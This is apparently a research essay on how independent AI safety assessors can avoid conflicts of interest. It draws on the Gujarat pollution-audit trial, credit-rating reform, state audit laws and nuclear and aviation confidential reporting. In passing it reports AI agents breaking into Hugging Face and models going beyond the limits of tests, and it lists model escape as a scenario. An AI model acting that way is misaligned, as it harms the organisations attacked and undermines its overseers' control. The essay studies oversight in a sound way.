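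A big consultancy such as Accenture would easily meet the cap because it has many other clients, but it also has more services besides assessment to sell to developers. A cap without limits on consulting could therefore shift assessment work to firms that depend less on assessment fees but have other reasons to please a developer.

METR would meet any cap on fees because it takes no money from AI companies. It would probably pass even if the cap counted free use of models. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident valued the free model use OpenAI gave them at about $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments METR had recently raised over six months. METR may have other free model use that it has not valued. The larger problem is that no cap on income can limit its dependence on access.

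### Staff who move between developers and assessors

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A researcher who has just left a developer might have to judge systems that they or their friends built, and one who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period gives old loyalties time to fade and makes the prospect of a job less immediate.

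Since 2002, a US rule has barred a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. This discourages a company from hiring its auditors into those jobs, because it would then have to find another audit firm.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods for evaluators who work inside a developer, but to protect the developer's secrets. A contract written for that purpose might stop an evaluator who had worked inside Anthropic from joining OpenAI, while leaving them free to join Anthropic. Yet the hope of a job at Anthropic would be the greatest threat to the evaluator's independence from Anthropic. An assessor that wants to protect its evaluators' independence should write its own cooling-off rule into their employment contracts and not rely on the developer's.

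The strongest objection to such rules is that few people can do this work. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's methods will keep more capable models aligned may require expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Many of those researchers work for developers, and assessors already recruit them. METR's technical staff include Joe Benton, who co-wrote safety research at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham, an economist who came from OpenAI. METR can compete for such people because, according to its *Careers* page, it matches the top developers' base salaries.

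Former employees can improve an assessment because they know which records a company keeps and which questions its official documents are likely to leave out. They may also be harsher than strangers, since some people leave a company because they disagree with how it is run. These points don't show whether any particular researcher is biased, but they do mean a ban on hiring from developers could easily make assessors less competent while making them more independent.

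The objection is weaker against narrower rules. METR has four developers to assess, so a researcher who had just left Anthropic could work on the other three for a year. During that time METR would lose some knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which would quickly go out of date anyway, but it would still have the researcher.

Brundage and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a recent employee does a narrow technical task as a subcontractor while somebody else leads the assessment. The Anthropic researcher could explain how a monitoring system works, for example, without deciding whether it is good enough. They admit that a lead auditor might be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. They also want to train academics, including graduate students, to do this work,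 which would make it easier to exclude people with conflicts.

More assessment organisations would not help much if the same few people moved between them. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research when Redwood and METR investigated the Hugging Face incident together, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. Changing jobs is not improper, but two organisations that share people are likely to share some blind spots.

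### What assessors have promised

Assessors have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluators, has produced a standard called AEF-1. METR and SecureBio helped write it, so assessors partly set these rules for themselves.

The table compares AEF-1, as Brundage et al. and SecureBio describe it, with METR's short public statement and Apollo's published norms. METR's statement also refers to a fuller conflict-of-interest policy and a separate set of principles for working with companies.

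| | METR | Apollo Research | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | Takes no funding from AI companies, and no donations from staff of frontier developers | Generally asks for a market rate; never accepts pay that depends on results | Pay must not depend on results |
| Other funding from companies it evaluates | None | No separate grants or investments | Assessor must disclose financial dependence |
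| Staff with a financial interest | Covered by a general promise to reduce conflicts where possible | Recused from that evaluation | Covered by the duty to disclose conflicts |
| Disclosure | Will disclose remaining conflicts in its reports on companies | No specific promise | Assessor must disclose potential conflicts |
| Free model use | Disclosed, but not described as a conflict | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name |
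| Private advice | Not described as a conflict | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Apollo, METR and AEF-1 are all clearest about money. Apollo's recusal rule is the most definite promise about individual staff, while METR goes furthest in refusing payment. But none of them says that giving a developer private advice creates a conflict, even though an assessor can end up reviewing its own unpaid advice. They give only a little more attention to free model use. METR discloses its free tokens but distinguishes them from funding, and AEF-1 would presumably require an assessor to disclose such tokens if they made the assessor financially dependent.

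SecureBio describes in more detail how it applies AEF-1. It accepts money for some assessments but not others, and says in every public report whether it was paid. It lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When the results are suitable for publication, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's. These promises protect candour more directly than a rule about fees, because they concern what the public gets to read.

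A written promise is also easier to enforce if outsiders can see whether the assessor kept it. A reader can check whether a report discloses who paid for it, but not whether an employee with a conflict of interest commented on a draft. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register would cost little to run, though it would reveal some private information about staff.

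### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard because it excludes nobody from the work. Even so, *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the AI evaluation reports it examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Disclosing a conflict also does not remove it, and in some experiments disclosure has made things worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more if their estimator was accurate, and others if their estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

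Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher figures when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate and their advisers earned more.

As an invented example, suppose the coins are worth $18. An adviser with a hidden conflict says $20, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $19. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $24. The estimator is more suspicious and takes off $3, but still guesses $21, so disclosure has increased the error from $1 to $3.

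The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. They found similar effects in further experiments, published in 2011 as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes another problem. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. Such pressure should matter less for a published AI assessment, since most readers never meet the assessor.

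Some studies have found more favourable effects of disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid conflicts of interest. When advisers had to disclose conflicts, more of them chose not to have one, and their advice improved. In 2019, Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms required advisers to put their clients first.

AI assessors have less reason to exaggerate than the volunteers with the jar, who were anonymous and would never see the estimators again. Assessors put their names to their reports, will want people to believe the next one, and have critics who can use a disclosure against them. But their readers face the same difficulty as the estimators, because a general statement that an assessor depends on developers for access doesn't tell them how much to discount its findings.

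A specific disclosure, like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, helps more. Readers can see which decisions were affected by METR's need for good relationships with companies, so they can be more suspicious of the lack of criticism of individual companies than of METR's conclusion about the industry.

The 2014 experiment also suggests that a duty to disclose would do the most good if it covered METR's private advice, because METR can decide how much advice to give and on what subjects. It can't avoid needing access, so disclosing that need wouldn't remove it. If METR had to publish a list of its recommendations to each developer, withholding any dangerous details until the developer had fixed the problem, it would have a reason to give only advice it was willing to defend in public. Readers of its next assessment could also see which parts of the developer's work METR had helped to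 shape.

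## Who should choose, pay and admit the assessor

An assessor can follow strict rules of its own and still depend on the developer, because the developer can choose a more lenient assessor next time or let nobody in. To end that dependence, someone other than the developer would have to choose the assessor, pay it, and decide whether it can see the models, records and staff. Transferring only one of these roles may change little. For example, METR accepts no money from developers, but they still decide whether to work with it and what to show it.

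The best evidence on taking away the first two powers comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and recommended improvements. The regulator could strip auditors of their certificates for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

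*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system. Of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system, which had four parts, and left the other 240 under the old one.

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
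- A central fund: auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study.
- Repeat checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

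The researchers also sent checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, to find out how honestly auditors were reporting. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the checkers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the checkers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed plants as within the legal limit.

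Under the new system, such false readings were about 80% less common. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the drop was not due to better auditors signing up for it. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably made the cuts because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the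 limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

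### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though the researchers randomised neither. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accurate auditors began to earn more. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect checks.

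Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being lenient, even if their readings are rechecked. An auditor whose fee is too low can't afford to take the measurements.

The experiment did not test admission, because plants in both groups were legally required to have an audit and could lose their water and electricity if they refused. Even so, between 26% and 36% of each group filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or were exempt, but others protested or risked the penalty.

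The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too bad to be a good comparison, and that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to show that independent auditors would do better. The first objection matters for AI because nobody has accused METR or Apollo Research of inventing measurements. If AI assessors are already mostly honest, taking power away from developers will improve the assessors' reports much less than the Gujarat trial improved the auditors' reports.

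The regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, describes the changes as part of what the experiment had tested. Neither source mentions pay for accuracy among the changes, so the permanent system seems milder than the experimental one.

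Repeat checks would be harder to use in AI because there are so few assessments. An auditing team in Gujarat could make 45 visits a year, three to each of 15 plants. If it faked the readings on ten visits and checkers repeated a fifth of all visits at random, the chance of missing all ten fakes would be about 11% (0.8^10). An AI assessor that wrote four reports a year and softened one would have an 80% chance of escaping detection at the same rate of checking. A second team would therefore have to recheck every important assessment.

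The checkers in Gujarat also had a clear standard, since two people who measure the same chimney properly should get similar results. But two AI assessors can disagree widely in good faith, and even METR's own two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far apart. If assessors earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might just learn to guess what that team would say. AI is easier to recheck in one respect, because the second team can test exactly the same model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

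### Why the United States didn't assign credit raters

Congress considered a similar reform for credit ratings, where the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. In May 2010 the Senate passed a plan, promoted by Senator Al Franken, to have a public body choose the agency that gives a structured bond its first rating. The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, weakened the plan by telling the SEC to study the idea first and then carry out the plan unless it decided that "an alternative system would better serve the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2010).

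In its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC asked whether a public or private utility, or a body run by the industry, could assign the rating agencies. Its staff reported in December 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), they thought random assignment might reduce the conflict of interest but might also fail because issuers could still seek additional ratings from agencies they liked. The staff also worried that some agencies would not take part.

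The staff compared assignment with changing an existing SEC programme and with finding other ways to pay the agencies. They recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes this as a call for more research before any decision. The SEC then chose not to make a rule. Because assignment was never tried in the American ratings market, its absence there is not evidence that it doesn't work.

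The staff's worry about additional ratings applies to AI too. If a public body assigned METR to a developer and METR's report was harsh, the developer could pay a friendlier firm for a second report and advertise that one. A rule could deal with this by making the assigned report public and requiring the developer to mention it whenever it cites another.

In 2020 an advisory subcommittee suggested to the SEC a milder reform, in which the issuer would still choose the rating agency but the bondholders would have to ratify the choice. In AI, a developer could propose an assessor, and a regulator or a group of large customers could reject it. The developer could then look for the skills it needed, but would find it harder to choose an assessor that obviously wouldn't challenge it.

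### Who could pay

Donors and developers currently provide most of the money for AI assessment. In an appendix to their proposal, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, regulators, business customers, and the whole industry through a levy. They don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on which works best.

Donations can help fund an assessor, as METR shows. It lists among its supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small paid contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. No developer can cut off this money. But donors can lose interest, and those who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming findings. Donations would also be an unreliable way to pay for an audit that the law requires every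 year.

Under a levy, each developer would pay a set amount into a fund, and the fund would pay the assessors, much as in the Gujarat experiment. A developer could not save money by finding a cheaper or more lenient assessor. If developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a hypothetical figure, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million a year that the UK AI Security Institute reports as its funding. The weak point is who runs the fund. If the developers ran it together, no single company could punish an assessor, but they might all agree to give less work to the strictest one.

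Something like a levy already exists on a small scale. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' AI safety laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These charges don't pay for outside assessments, but a legislature could extend them to do so.

Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. This gives an insurer a reason to want an honest assessor, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays out at most $500 million and an accident does $10 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $9.5 billion. It may also want to keep the developer's business, and a developer free to choose its insurer can pick one that uses undemanding assessors. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI from their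 coverage.

Customers would overlook different risks. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it will harm patients, but has less reason to pay for tests of whether terrorists could misuse it, or for tests of models that the developer uses only internally. Each hospital would also prefer to let another pay and then read the results. Rating agencies stopped charging investors partly for this reason.

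### What the law requires

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent outside evaluations, including after a model is on the market, at least when they can find qualified assessors. This leaves the search, and presumably the choice, to the developer. Because there are few qualified assessors, it may also give a reluctant developer an excuse to go without one. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

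Neither California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the Californian law. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and on government bodies to check what the developers say. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to build up its supply of evaluators.

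Illinois has gone further by requiring any developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any failures and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, and up to $3 million after that.

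This law requires developers to have an auditor but lets them choose and hire it. It also requires the auditor to give advice, so if a developer keeps the same auditor, that auditor will be judging its own recommendations a year later. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would help a developer find and fix problems early, but the developer could also use trials to find out which auditor was easiest to please. European rules for medical devices don't let notified bodies carry out such trials.

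BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* includes access among the matters the Illinois law covers. Access matters because requiring a developer to hire an auditor achieves little if the developer can decide which records the auditor sees.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI assessors, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as creating a framework for independent assessment. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.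 A registry could keep out incompetent firms, but the developer would presumably still choose its own auditor from the list.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. However, the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so Illinois's audit requirement may not survive until 2028.

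The table shows who holds each power in five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who decides on admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The law |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | The law |
| METR's assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | The developer |
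| Illinois audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The law, though what the auditor can see depends on the access rules |

A developer can refuse to give METR access but can't cut off its income. Under the Illinois system, the developer must have an auditor but can replace one it dislikes. Of the two, METR would therefore gain more from a legal right of entry, and the Illinois auditors more from a levy.

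Governments could also use their position as customers to make developers admit assessors. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. A developer could refuse an audit, but it would lose the contract.

### Capture by the state

If a public body chose the assessors, politicians might influence its choices. In April 2026, Transformer relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department reportedly changed its mind as Burns was starting the job, and Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, was expected to get the post. This shows that the leadership of a government tester can change suddenly, though not that anyone wanted softer tests.

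Governments also have other business with developers. That same month, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, while President Trump said a defence deal with the company was possible. A government in such a dispute may want a harsh or a mild report for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers also lobby governments. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on this in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

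Drawing assessors by lot would help, because nobody would pick the assessor for a particular report. But somebody would still decide which organisations were in the draw. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, like the board that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up to inspect American company auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could make individual decisions, such as withdrawing an auditor's accreditation, without ministers.

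### Too few experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the developers work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, and that Apollo Research has about 15 to 20 staff. A simple lottery could assign biologists to judge whether AI agents might escape human control. The lottery would have to be limited to organisations with the right skills, and for some questions there might be only two or three.

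A new assessor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this is costly. If a public body gave an assessor a fixed three-year term, the developer couldn't drop the assessor after a harsh first report. The assessor would also have little reason to please the developer in the third year, as long as the developer had no say in the assessor's next job.

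With so few assessors, a law also depends on their willingness to work under it. The Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies legally liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. In 2010 the three largest agencies objected to the use of their ratings in those documents, which threatened to shut down the market for bonds backed by loans, so the SEC in effect suspended the liability for those bonds indefinitely. If lawmakers made AI assessors liable for every mistake, METR and others might refuse the work.

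### Security

A developer that can't choose its assessor might have to show its secrets to an organisation with poor security. A thief who copied an unreleased model could use it without its safeguards. OpenAI had reason to worry about outside testing after its models went beyond the intended limits of tests at two assessors in 2026.

Lawmakers could deal with much of this by requiring assessors to have good security before they enter the draw. The most sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises, where a few members of the assessor's team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential acquirers. A developer could also have the right to object to a particular assessor on security grounds, as long as someone else decided whether the objection was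 justified.

### Compliance in place of willing help

A legal duty could also make developers less helpful. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI searched again when its first set of transcripts proved inadequate. A developer that was only obeying the law might hand over only the records it had to and send a lawyer to every interview.

Compliance is also a narrower question than safety. The Illinois auditor must check whether the developer obeys the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A developer could pass with a weak framework and a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" if standards are low or fall behind the technology.

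Voluntary assessment works worst with the developers that most need it, because a company with something to hide can decline. A legally required audit sets a minimum for those companies, and others can still invite METR to look at more. But they may stop inviting METR once they have an official audit to show the public. If the Illinois law takes effect as planned, researchers could check for this by comparing what developers show METR in 2027 with what they show it after the audits begin.

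## How developer staff can speak freely to assessors

A developer's own staff can give an assessor some of the most useful warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a possible example from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI in October 2026. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. They gave this warning months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. An assessor who had heard this warning could have asked to examine the monitoring before the break-in.

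Employees who fear publicity or dismissal may keep safety warnings to themselves. The nuclear power and aviation industries have dealt with this for decades by letting people confide in one organisation while another enforces the rules.

### Private reviews of nuclear plants

In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they caught the mistake in time. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though their reactor came from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 they made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

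The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO and helps pay for it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and gives the managers a confidential report and a grade. The public never sees the review, but a poor one is still embarrassing and expensive because the heads of the other companies learn the grade and the industry's insurer considers it when setting premiums.

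A separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plants and keeps its own inspectors at each one. It publishes its findings and can fine a plant or shut it down. NRC staff may read INPO's reports at the plant, but INPO does not publish them. The law also requires plants to report certain safety events to the NRC, whatever they have told INPO.

American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since INPO began its reviews. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants later began selling their power in competitive markets, where an unplanned shutdown costs the owner a lot of money.

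INPO's private criticism does not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's two top executives soon left. The managers could ignore INPO's concerns until a regulator acted in public, and people who lived near the plant knew nothing of them.

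In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public. The court accepted that a regulator may learn less if companies fear publication. This may well be true, but the public then has to trust INPO and the NRC to act on what they know.

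### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead.

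Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They put their names on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then return the strip with a date stamp and remove anything that might identify the reporter. They add many of the anonymous accounts to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards.

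The FAA funds the system but may not use the reports to punish people, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was not deliberate and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

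NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume suggests that people trust NASA, although some surely report mainly to protect their licences. The volume does not show how many accidents the system has prevented. Researchers also cannot use the reports to work out how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

In 2007, however, NASA refused to give the Associated Press the results of a separate safety survey of thousands of pilots, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. NASA's administrator then told Congress that this had been the wrong reason, and NASA published an edited version of the results. An organisation that relies on an industry's cooperation can evidently end up protecting the industry's image as well as the people who report to it.

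### Keeping the adviser and the judge apart

INPO belongs to the companies it reviews, so it would make a poor independent judge. But it can be a useful adviser because the NRC does the judging. Two teams inside one organisation would protect staff less, because both would report to the same leaders, who could pass on what the advisers had heard.

In both aviation and nuclear power, people know in advance what the adviser will pass on. Pilots know that NASA will share the lesson but not their names, unless they describe a crime or an accident. Nuclear operators know which events they must report to the NRC. These limits let people speak freely without letting them keep a disaster secret by telling the adviser in confidence.

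AI doesn't have this division between adviser and judge. METR did both jobs in its 2026 pilot, writing a private report for each of the four companies and then a public one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also helps developers fix weaknesses, and developers give it access voluntarily. If METR stopped publishing judgements and became an INPO for AI, no equivalent of the NRC would take over the judging.

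Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress could create an agency with that power. The agency could do its own inspections and publish its own verdicts, while another body heard staff in confidence.

Anonymity would still be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report that a pilot misread a chart could have come from thousands of people, but only a handful may know about a flaw in one training run. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If they had quoted one anonymously, colleagues would have had only nine people to guess from, and a technical detail might have identified the speaker. Assessors could combine what several people said, or use a tip to find a document that proves the same point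 and cite only the document.

### What METR's confidentiality rules protect

METR's six levels of confidentiality cover relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as access to unreleased models. METR uses mock questioning to train new staff to handle sensitive questions. It also warns them that they can reveal confidential information by confirming that METR does not have access to a model, or by betting in a public prediction market on a subject they may have inside knowledge of. Staff record slips and near misses, somewhat as pilots report theirs to NASA, and review what went wrong.

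These rules mainly protect developers' secrets from outsiders. METR's published overview of the policy does not mention protecting a developer's employees from their own employer. A codename that hides an Anthropic model from a journalist does not protect an Anthropic engineer who criticises a manager in a Slack channel that other Anthropic staff can read. METR may well protect such people in practice, but an engineer deciding whether to speak would want a written promise.

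METR could promise to interview employees privately, without managers present, keep the notes on its own systems, and not tell the developer who said what. A developer would find this easier to accept because METR's existing rules require its staff to protect any trade secrets an employee mentions.

### What should not stay confidential

The same agreement should specify which findings an assessor will pass on even if the developer objects. The table applies the principles of the nuclear and aviation systems to AI.

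| Finding | Who should learn of it | What the assessor can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and near misses that staff volunteer | Managers who can fix them, and other developers if the lesson applies to them | Names and identifying details |
| A serious weakness that managers will not fix, or pressure on staff to keep quiet | The board, and the regulator if the board does nothing | Names, unless the staff agree |
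| A model that has escaped the developer's control, or a false safety claim to the authorities | The regulator, immediately | Unrelated trade secrets |
| An attack on another organisation | That organisation immediately, and the public once it is safe | Details that would help attackers |
| The assessor's overall conclusion, and any important limits on its evidence | The public | Technical details that are secret or dangerous |

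Assessors should not rely on managers to tell the board about problems. In questions dated September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, what part the committee had played in the work with independent auditors, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. An assessor able to contact the committee directly could make sure it heard about serious problems promptly.

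Assessors and developers will disagree about what counts as serious. The aviation rules work partly because "accident" has a legal definition, but OpenAI said in September that the AI industry had no standard for reporting incidents. Until it has one, the contract could list examples and let the assessor decide doubtful cases. Some developers would refuse such terms, which is one reason to put them into law.

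### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the end of September 2026, shortly after promising outside evaluators more access, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI did not tell him which messages it objected to and put nothing in writing (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

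Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she later asked the IT department to remove that access. They say the department didn't, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also say that they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was working on it.

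OpenAI disputes their version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, writes that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. METR declined to comment.

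The two accounts may partly describe the same events. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered too sensitive, he could say OpenAI fired him for how he talked to METR, and OpenAI could say it fired him for mishandling information. To judge who was right, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rules in force at the time, and know whether OpenAI had let other staff do the same thing.

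Some of the messages may no longer exist. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to delete messages automatically. A leaker might do this to hide evidence, but a researcher with nothing to hide might do it for security. Either way, nobody can use the deleted messages to clear themselves. Staff would be better protected with an approved channel in which the assessor kept the records and managers could see them only if a dispute arose.

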